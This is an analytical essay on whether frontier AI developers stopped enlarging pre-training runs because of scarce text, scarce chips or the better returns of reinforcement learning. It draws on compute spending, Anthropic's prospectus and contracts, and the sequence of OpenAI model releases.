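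DePue recommends the data-labeling industry as an investment and says he has first-hand experience of how much the quality of its products varies. He does not disclose his own financial interests in the essay, so it is unclear what he stands to gain. One commenter on the essay doubted that companies would hand over their private knowledge, since doing so could destroy their advantage. The commenter suggested that models could instead learn on the job from a customer's data, without passing it back to the developer. That would ease the shortage DePue describes, but only if developers can get models to learn from far fewer examples.

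The speakers differ considerably in which claims they make:

| Speaker | Public text is finite | Text already limits some runs | Data runs short before hardware by about 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, December 2024 | Yes | Yes, at "peak data" | Implied, without a date |
| Musk, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, since 2024 | No claim |
| GPT-4.5 team, April 2025 | No claim | Yes, for some of the data | No claim |
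| Sutskever, November 2025 | Yes | No, "at some point" | Implied, without a date |
| Borgeaud, December 2025 | Implied | Yes, as a shift under way | No claim |
| DePue, July 2026 | Yes | Soon | Yes, as a limit on automation |

The people with direct knowledge of recent frontier runs made the narrowest claims. Only DePue links a shortage to 2030, and he means a different kind of data from the general text used in pre-training.

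### Research on learning more from less

If developers believe that text is scarce, they should be working on methods that learn more from each page. One of the GPT-4.5 speakers predicted this shift. The speaker said that deep learning had focused on compute efficiency for decades, and that researchers would now be "stacking data efficiency wins", 10% here and 20% there. The speaker also thought it foolish to predict that this progress would stop.

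Such gains could offset much of a shortage of text if they multiply. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that keeps using the same stock of text has to get 2.2 times as much from each token as the year before. That takes four or five improvements of 20% a year, or eight or nine of 10%. About eight improvements of 20% would make up for the fourfold shortage of text in the earlier example of a capped run. But the gains may overlap, because two methods can correct the same weakness.

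The speakers also gave a reason to expect that better algorithms could learn more from the same text. A few useful concepts are common in the world's text, but most are rare. If a model needs 100 examples to learn a concept, it needs ten times as much text to learn concepts that are a tenth as common. A method that needed only ten examples could learn those rarer concepts without any new text. People seem to need very few examples, and the speakers thought current algorithms were far from matching them.

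DePue accepts that much more efficient methods may appear, but thinks progress on them is slow and hard to predict. He also points out that no method can learn from text that nobody has written. More efficient methods would therefore help models learn rare knowledge, but not private or unrecorded knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that companies have put people and money into the problem. OpenAI had a researcher, Selsam, working on data efficiency. The Decoder reported that Sutskever wants models to learn more as people do, and that he says he has ideas for achieving this but can no longer discuss such things freely. In January 2026 Flapping Airplanes, a startup founded to build models that need far less data, announced $180 million in funding. Its investors acted on the belief that present methods waste data, which is stronger evidence than a public statement of that belief.

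Even so, this evidence is ambiguous. A startup cannot buy the largest clusters, so it has reason to look for an advantage elsewhere whether or not the leading developers are short of text. Efficient learning would be valuable even if public text were unlimited, because customers want models that can learn a new task from a few examples. The $180 million is also small compared with the $10 billion assumed earlier for a single large training run.

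The leading developers' own largest training runs would provide better evidence, particularly if they showed whether developers use extra computing to get by with less text, as in the method that Xu and colleagues tested. But developers keep the details of pre-training secret, and a company that found a large gain in data efficiency would have particular reason not to publish it. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence against a shortage.

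## The view that developers are short of hardware

The case for a hardware shortage is based on what AI developers have bought, whereas most of the warnings about data came from talks and interviews, which committed the speakers to little. Developers have signed contracts for chips, buildings and power that run into the 2030s, and in 2026 some still had too few chips to serve all the customers who wanted to use their models.

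### Spending and contracts

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

OpenAI started from a larger base. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Greg Brockman, its president, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

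Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because in October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The largest deals, from the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, are these:

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
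| Broadcom | Google's TPU chips, on lease | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium chips and others | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
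| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 | In limited cases |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | Only for breach or late delivery |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125 to $150 billion | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Unknown; payment depends on delivery |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

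Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ widely because they count different things. Tom's Hardware reaches $782 to $807 billion by including maximum amounts and capacity that may never arrive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $542 to $567 billion. Reuters had reported a minimum of $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would therefore have to pay about $410 billion regardless of use, which equals some ten years of spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

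Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay the firm part of its compute commitments even if demand is lower than expected, while its own customers can leave at any time.

Outside investors have also taken on part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years, and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centers. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion have no such protection and would be repaid last,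 yet they accepted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

The large cloud companies, which own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, are spending even more. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These totals also include chips for ranking advertisements and for renting to other customers.

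### Customers without chips

*Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that in late March 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time. In April GitHub paused new sign-ups for its coding assistant, Copilot. Frequent outages at Anthropic were driving some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic would probably have bought more chips rather than lose those customers if it could have done so quickly and at a reasonable price.

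Anthropic was not short of money at the end of June, when it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Its compute bill for the quarter was $5.6 billion. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds its forecast, it has to pay more for short-term capacity.

In May, Anthropic also agreed to rent data center capacity from a competitor, xAI. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The rent was nearly $1.25 billion a month, according to Techopedia, and later deals will raise it to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. IDC (2026), a market research firm, took the agreement as a sign that the supply of Nvidia chips did not fully meet the needs of the largest laboratories. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are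 also competitors, and it warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

Prices also point to a shortage. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Prices usually fall like this as better chips arrive. In the first months of 2026 the trend reversed, and Epoch AI reported that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30%.

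Demand had grown faster than the capacity to meet it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Measured only by the arithmetic chips can perform, capacity grew 2.6-fold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use because prices and products change, but the usage limits and higher chip rents support the same conclusion.

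Anthropic told investors in a prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so this deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But the claim also makes the company look good to prospective shareholders, because it means customers want more than the company can sell.

Part of the shortage probably came from a forecasting error. In December 2025 Dario Amodei criticized unnamed competitors who "pull the risk dial too far", and the following February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and would probably suffer for it. OpenAI had ordered more compute. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute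 crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* said OpenAI's larger supply was one reason its coding tool could offer more usage for the money.

Anthropic's later orders fit this explanation. In April its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described a deal for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 as the company's largest compute commitment so far, made "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth" (Quartz, 2026). A shortage caused by ordering too cautiously ends when the next chips arrive, so it is weak evidence about the limits developers will face in 2030.

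### Memory, power and the years to 2030

Other limits will take longer to overcome. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were still the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, according to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Scarcity explains only part of the increase, because newer chips also carry more memory.

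A memory shortage affects serving more than pre-training. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. In pre-training it can process many tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic for each number it reads. Developers could therefore be very short of memory to serve customers while having enough arithmetic capacity for a large training run.

Electricity was also scarce. The head of a cloud company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew. Anthropic's building program uses five sites from several developers because land with a large grid connection and permits is hard to find. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Power, like text, can therefore be the scarcest input while making up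 only a small part of the total cost.

The case for a hardware limit around 2030 depends more on the share of the world's chips that developers already use than on these queues. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was probably under half of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 15% to 20%, but Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for these two companies.

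They can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for now, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if the two have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its annual spending on AI hardware each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

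Developers' contracts are consistent with an expectation that chips will stay scarce. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who expected plenty of them in 2030 would do better to wait than to fix a price now. Anthropic has instead arranged for deliveries as late as 2031. But suppliers may have insisted on long contracts, because their lenders want years of guaranteed payments before they finance a data center. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a contract's length was the developer's choice.

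### The small share of the final training run

Even a lasting chip shortage would not necessarily limit the largest training runs, which take only a small part of the computing that developers buy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on all their research computing with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models:

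| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their research budgets when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing the model's training compute by the useful work a chip does in an hour, then multiplying the result by a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The rest of each budget went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research.

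The percentages are rough, especially for MiniMax. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and that model could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the operations performed was probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill for the year.

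Companies divide their computing between research and customers differently. OpenAI used most of its computing for research in 2024 and split it about evenly in 2025. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the customers' share was at most 44%. Neither company has published what its final training runs cost in 2026.

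Anthropic's internal use includes running its model, Claude, for its own staff. At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Some of what developers count as research is therefore inference, which needs chips but no new training text.

### Whether customers and training compete for chips

Supporters of the hardware view can reply that all these uses share one pool of chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a company can move chips freely between uses, a surge in customers raises the cost of a training run, because the company could be earning money by using those chips to serve customers.

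Using computing for training instead of serving customers can cost a developer a lot of revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.4 billion of computing for paying customers, or almost $7 per dollar of computing. At that average, a training run that diverted $1 billion of computing from customers would lose nearly $7 billion in revenue. The true loss would be smaller, because many users who reach their limits pay a fixed monthly fee and would not pay more for extra use. But even at a third of the average, computing would be worth more than twice its price.

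The same figures suggest that the shortage affected Anthropic's customers more than its researchers. The company kept at least two-thirds of its compute budget for research and internal use while demand exceeded supply. Either it expected research to be worth more than the lost sales, or it could not easily switch those chips to serving customers. In both cases, it had computing power available for a larger training run.

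OpenAI's supply of chips shows how large such a run could have been. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B each performed about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a 100-day run would have needed these shares of OpenAI's computing power:

| Training run (FLOP) | Share at the end of 2025 | Share at the end of 2026, if computing power quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶, as for Grok 4 | 8% | 2% |
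| 1×10²⁷ | 17% | 4% |
| 5×10²⁷ | 83% | 21% |
| 5×10²⁸ | 830% | 210% |

A shortage of hardware is a good explanation for why no one is known to have trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute by the end of 2025. OpenAI would have had to use 83% of its chips for more than three months, when it needed about half of them for customers. But it could have doubled Grok 4's compute with 17% of its chips, and by late 2026 a tenfold increase would have needed only about a fifth of them. If chips alone had limited the largest training runs, someone should have trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 by then.

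Colossus 1 is a more direct example. At the same rate, its chips could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Yet xAI, which held the record, rented the site to a competitor for up to $15 billion a year. It was still expanding Colossus 2, so it had not given up large training runs, but it evidently valued the rent more than another run on Colossus 1. A shortage of text could explain this, and so could a lack of customers for xAI's models or a better use of its remaining chips.

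Chips for serving customers and chips for research are also less interchangeable than the reply requires. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on some of their own chips, which the developers may be unable to reassign to research. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used this way could have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own computing power, and that such arrangements accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. A large training run also needs many chips with fast connections between them, while a company can serve customers from scattered sites and several kinds of chip. A developer might therefore relieve a shortage for its customers without gaining capacity for its largest training run.

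### What the contracts imply about data

Anthropic and its lenders could lose a great deal if the chips had no profitable use. By signing these contracts, Anthropic has shown that it does not expect a data shortage to make the chips unprofitable. This rules out one extreme forecast, in which the lack of new text stops models from improving, cheaper competitors catch up and customers stop paying enough to cover the rent.

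Anthropic may want these chips without expecting to find enough text for ever larger pre-training runs, because the chips have other uses. According to thezvi, the company's business plan depends on using its models to develop better ones, which requires a lot of computing but not necessarily more human writing. Its lenders need even less confidence in pre-training, since they are repaid as long as Anthropic pays the rent.

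Chip orders would change little even if a developer stopped doing final training runs. Given how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, dropping those runs would have cut its need for computing by about 7%. A company that quadruples its computing power every year makes up that amount in about three weeks. If half of OpenAI's other research spending had also depended on larger runs, the cut would have been about 40%, or four and a half months of growth. An outsider could easily miss a difference of that size in contracts that last five to ten years.

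## The view that reinforcement learning simply paid better

Developers' chip orders do not show how much of the hardware they meant for pre-training. The third explanation for how they divided it is that RL improved models more for the same money. If this is right, the stall in pre-training was temporary, and developers should have returned to larger pre-training runs once they had used up the cheap gains from RL and new data centers had opened.

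The shift to RL began amid reports of disappointing results. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Sutskever had said the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported trouble with Orion, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. Altman had told OpenAI's staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Some employees who had used the model said it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and one said it might not beat earlier models at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and said the synthetic text used to fill the gap made new models resemble old ones.

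The comparison with GPT-4 was unfavorable to Orion (GPT-4.5) because Orion had a smaller increase in training compute over its predecessor. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 80 times the training compute of GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used only about ten times that of GPT-4. If every tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, Orion should have improved on GPT-4 only about half as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

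By then OpenAI had already improved its models another way with o1, released in September 2024. It probably made o1 by using RL to train its existing model GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering. o1 did far better than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

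### How RL on checkable tasks works

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explained the purpose of reinforcement learning in a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Pre-training gives a model an intuitive sense of how to answer a question, but some questions need intermediate work. For example, most people can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper, but hardly anyone can do it instantly. Published text mostly contains the results of such work, because people seldom write down their thoughts along the way. A model therefore has little text that shows the intermediate steps, and has to discover useful ones by trial and error.

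The training usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with a long chain of reasoning and a final answer.
3. A grader scores each attempt by comparing the answer with the known one or by running the code.
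4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the reasoning in the successful attempts becomes more likely and the reasoning in the failed ones less likely.
5. The updated model tries the next set of problems.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning shows how small the reinforcement learning (RL) stage can be. Microsoft ran 90 rounds with 64 problems each and had the model attempt every problem eight times, for about 46,000 attempts in all. At around 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model wrote about 460 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. But Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so RL was only part of its reasoning training.

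Reinforcement learning works best where grading is reliable. In April 2026 Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had started with mathematics and programming because a computer can verify the answers perfectly. He said a poem was much harder to grade. OpenAI has since moved to more open-ended tasks by giving a model a list of criteria and having it grade the attempts.

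### From a million dollars to hundreds of millions

RL was still a cheap addition to a model in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the RL stage took for models whose developers had published enough detail:

| Model | Developer | RL compute (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | Under 1×10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | About 1×10²³ | Under 1% |
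| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | About 6×10²³ | About 20% |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after the first version of o1, and the two models had similar test scores. R1's RL stage cost only about $1 million, but that was a fifth of the cost of pre-training because DeepSeek's base model had also been cheap. Microsoft and Nvidia spent less on RL, partly because they could copy reasoning from existing models, so R1 is the better guide to what a leading developer had to spend.

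OpenAI's o3 model came out about four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, according to a chart OpenAI presented at the launch. The chart almost certainly counted only RL compute. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" and said companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

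It is less clear how much spending on RL had grown by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4's whole training run at around $500 million but doesn't divide it between pretraining and RL. An even split would put RL at $250 million, about 250 times its cost for R1.

Epoch AI calculated that tenfold increases in RL compute every few months would bring it up to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which Epoch put at about fourfold a year.

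### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed the old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

Epoch AI explained this by the difference in returns. Until late 2024, most developers had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new RL methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for a similar gain from tripling pre-training.

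Epoch AI estimated that the new methods also let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. The developer in the example, whose figures are illustrative, could then spend $22 million instead of $202 million, with $20 million going to pre-training and $2 million to post-training. Epoch AI thought that GPT-4.5 had actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4's $500 million.

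The example also shows when RL's advantage should end. If every tripling of either stage stays equally useful, a developer following the equal-gain rule would use the same amount of compute for each. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, RL has to grow a hundredfold to reach that point. At the rate Epoch AI cited, tenfold every four months, that takes only eight months. After that, a developer gains most by enlarging both stages together.

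This explains why OpenAI wanted more RL, but not why it chose a smaller base model. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained the smaller model until it had used just as much compute. Epoch AI thought OpenAI was short of time, computing for experiments and post-training data. RL at a new scale takes many trial runs, and these need more computing with a larger model, because the model has to generate every attempt. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

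Epoch AI inferred these obstacles from outside OpenAI. They complicate the claim that RL simply gave better returns, because computing for experiments is hardware and tasks for RL are a kind of data. Even if OpenAI preferred RL for its returns, a shortage of chips or tasks could still have limited how much RL it could do.

OpenAI's demand for hardware did not fall either. Epoch AI estimated, based on projections reported by The Information, that the company's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

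Other developers also kept their best models small. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most top-ranked models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The much larger training runs of the period did not produce clearly better models.

### What the tenfold saving measures

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's ordinary models to their training compute. It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Other tests and model pairs gave ratios between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

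Part of this gain came from longer answers. With extended reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as with it off. Epoch AI estimated that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the model's gain. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about three, so training alone would cut the $200 million of pre-training only to about $65 million. The developer would pay for the rest of the improvement each time a customer asked a question.

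The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location. OpenAI itself reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. RL helps most on questions with easily checked answers, which test designers also favor. A tenfold saving on mathematics could therefore come with a much smaller saving on the work many customers want done.

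Further increases in RL seem to bring more ordinary gains. In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's models at different answer lengths. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. On two tests, GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not confirmed one.

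Whether such a gain is worth the money depends on how much the developer already spends on RL. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on answering customers. A model that gave equally good answers with a third of the tokens would save it about $670 million a year. That saving would easily justify raising RL spending from $2 million to $20 million, but an increase from $200 million to $2 billion would take almost three years to recoup, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

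### Whether RL was a retreat from exhausted text

A supporter of the data-shortage view could accept all this and still argue that developers invested heavily in RL because they had no good text left for larger pre-training runs. The employees who spoke to The Information described such a shortage, and GPT-4.5's developers later said that some kinds of data had begun to limit their work.

If useful text had run out, GPT-4.5 should have performed worse than its compute implied. tmychow tested this with eight text models from Meta's Llama 3 family, all released within eight months in 2024. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta presumably used similar methods for all of them, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow extended the relationship between compute and scores to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute, and found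 that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend.

In tmychow's view, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because of the models OpenAI had released since GPT-4. Better data and post-training had made GPT-4o about as good as GPT-4 or better at a fraction of its size. At launch, GPT-4.5 also scored below o3-mini, which was about 50 times cheaper. Within a month and a half, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

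The trend test assumes that GPT-4.5 used about six times the compute of the largest Llama model, so it extends the curve well beyond the data. One reader objected that post-training had improved and might have become more focused on the tests, which would hide a weak base model. No one outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4.5 used. tmychow's assumption implies about 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI once listed a low-precision estimate of 6.4×10²⁵. If the lower figure is right, GPT-4.5 performed well above the trend.

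The test was also too rough to detect a mild text shortage, because at this scale even half the ideal amount of text gives nearly the same result. tmychow's finding therefore counts against a severe shortage, like the one Sutskever's "peak data" suggests, but not against the milder one that GPT-4.5's developers described.

The timing also fits poorly with a retreat from pre-training. According to McGrew, OpenAI began developing its approach to reasoning in 2021, before it had trained GPT-4. It also kept preparing for larger pre-training runs while it scaled up RL. Brockman said in April 2026 that he had spent most of the past 18 months on the hardware and software for such runs, so he started around the time of o1 and the first reports about Orion. If OpenAI had thought pre-training was finished, its president would have had little reason to do this.

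McGrew gave a different reason for the pause in pre-training. Each increase in a model's intelligence takes exponentially more compute, and a large pre-training run can occupy a whole data center for months. A company has to wait years for a new data center before it can train the next model, but it can improve reasoning within six months. McGrew had left OpenAI by then and had less reason to promote its plans, although he had helped lead its work on reasoning and may have been inclined to think well of that work. His explanation combines better returns with a hardware limit and does not include a shortage of text.

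DeepSeek had far fewer chips than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, yet like Google and Anthropic it released a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's o1. A general shortage of text cannot have driven DeepSeek to do this. Its base model took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the compute-optimal amount of data for that much compute is only 3 trillion tokens, about 1% of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the usable stock. Even if DeepSeek had used ten times as many tokens, most of the stock would have been left. For both DeepSeek and OpenAI, a large improvement through RL cost much less than one through pre-training.

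But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of the developers were probably copying OpenAI, and RL was so cheap at first that almost any developer would have wanted it. A company would spend $1 million on a large improvement whether it was short of text, chips, or neither.

Developers differed more in what they did with pre-training. xAI had plenty of chips and expanded both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Its Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and five months later Grok 4 used about five times as much. OpenAI cut back pre-training for GPT-5. If public text had been too scarce for larger runs, xAI should have met the same limit. xAI's record-sized training set suggests that OpenAI had a choice, even if it judged the remaining text to be poor.

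### The return to larger pre-training runs

tmychow had predicted that pre-training would come back. RL has to cover each field that customers care about, which is expensive, and training in one field can harm a model's skills in another. Long chains of reasoning also make answers expensive, and a larger model may need fewer tokens to reach the same result. Epoch AI made a more specific prediction in September 2025. GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because RL would soon be too large a part of the budget to keep growing faster than the rest.

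OpenAI released GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, on April 23, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, it was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. Brockman had described it to Kantrowitz as "a new pretrain" that brought together about two years of research. He also credited better base models for much of the improvement in OpenAI's models in December 2025, so the company may have made smaller changes to its pre-training before Spud.

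Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether models had become good enough that developers could stop making pre-training runs larger. Brockman replied that the gains from each stage of training multiply. A model with better pre-training makes fewer mistakes when it starts RL and learns faster from them. But OpenAI had also learned to consider how expensive a model would be to run, because RL requires the model to generate a huge number of attempts. A base model can therefore be too large for the RL its developer wants to do.

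GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had never before used so many GPUs for pre-training (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, refers to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

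OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute. Brockman declined to discuss its internal details in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and Epoch AI had announced no estimate among its latest work by mid-November. But a rough calculation from the hardware is possible. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. If OpenAI used them as efficiently as Meta used its H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 of them would perform these totals:

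| Length of pre-training | Source of the length | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Infobae, low end | 8×10²⁶ | 1.6 times |
| 120 days | Infobae, high end | 1×10²⁷ | 2 times |
| About 180 days | *GPT 6* | 1.6×10²⁷ | 3 times |

The shorter lengths come from Infobae's news article *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which gives no source for them and puts the operating cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The longest comes from *GPT 6*, an unofficial tracker that estimates pre-training ran from about January to July 2026. OpenAI may not have used all the chips for the whole period, and lower-precision arithmetic could have doubled their output.

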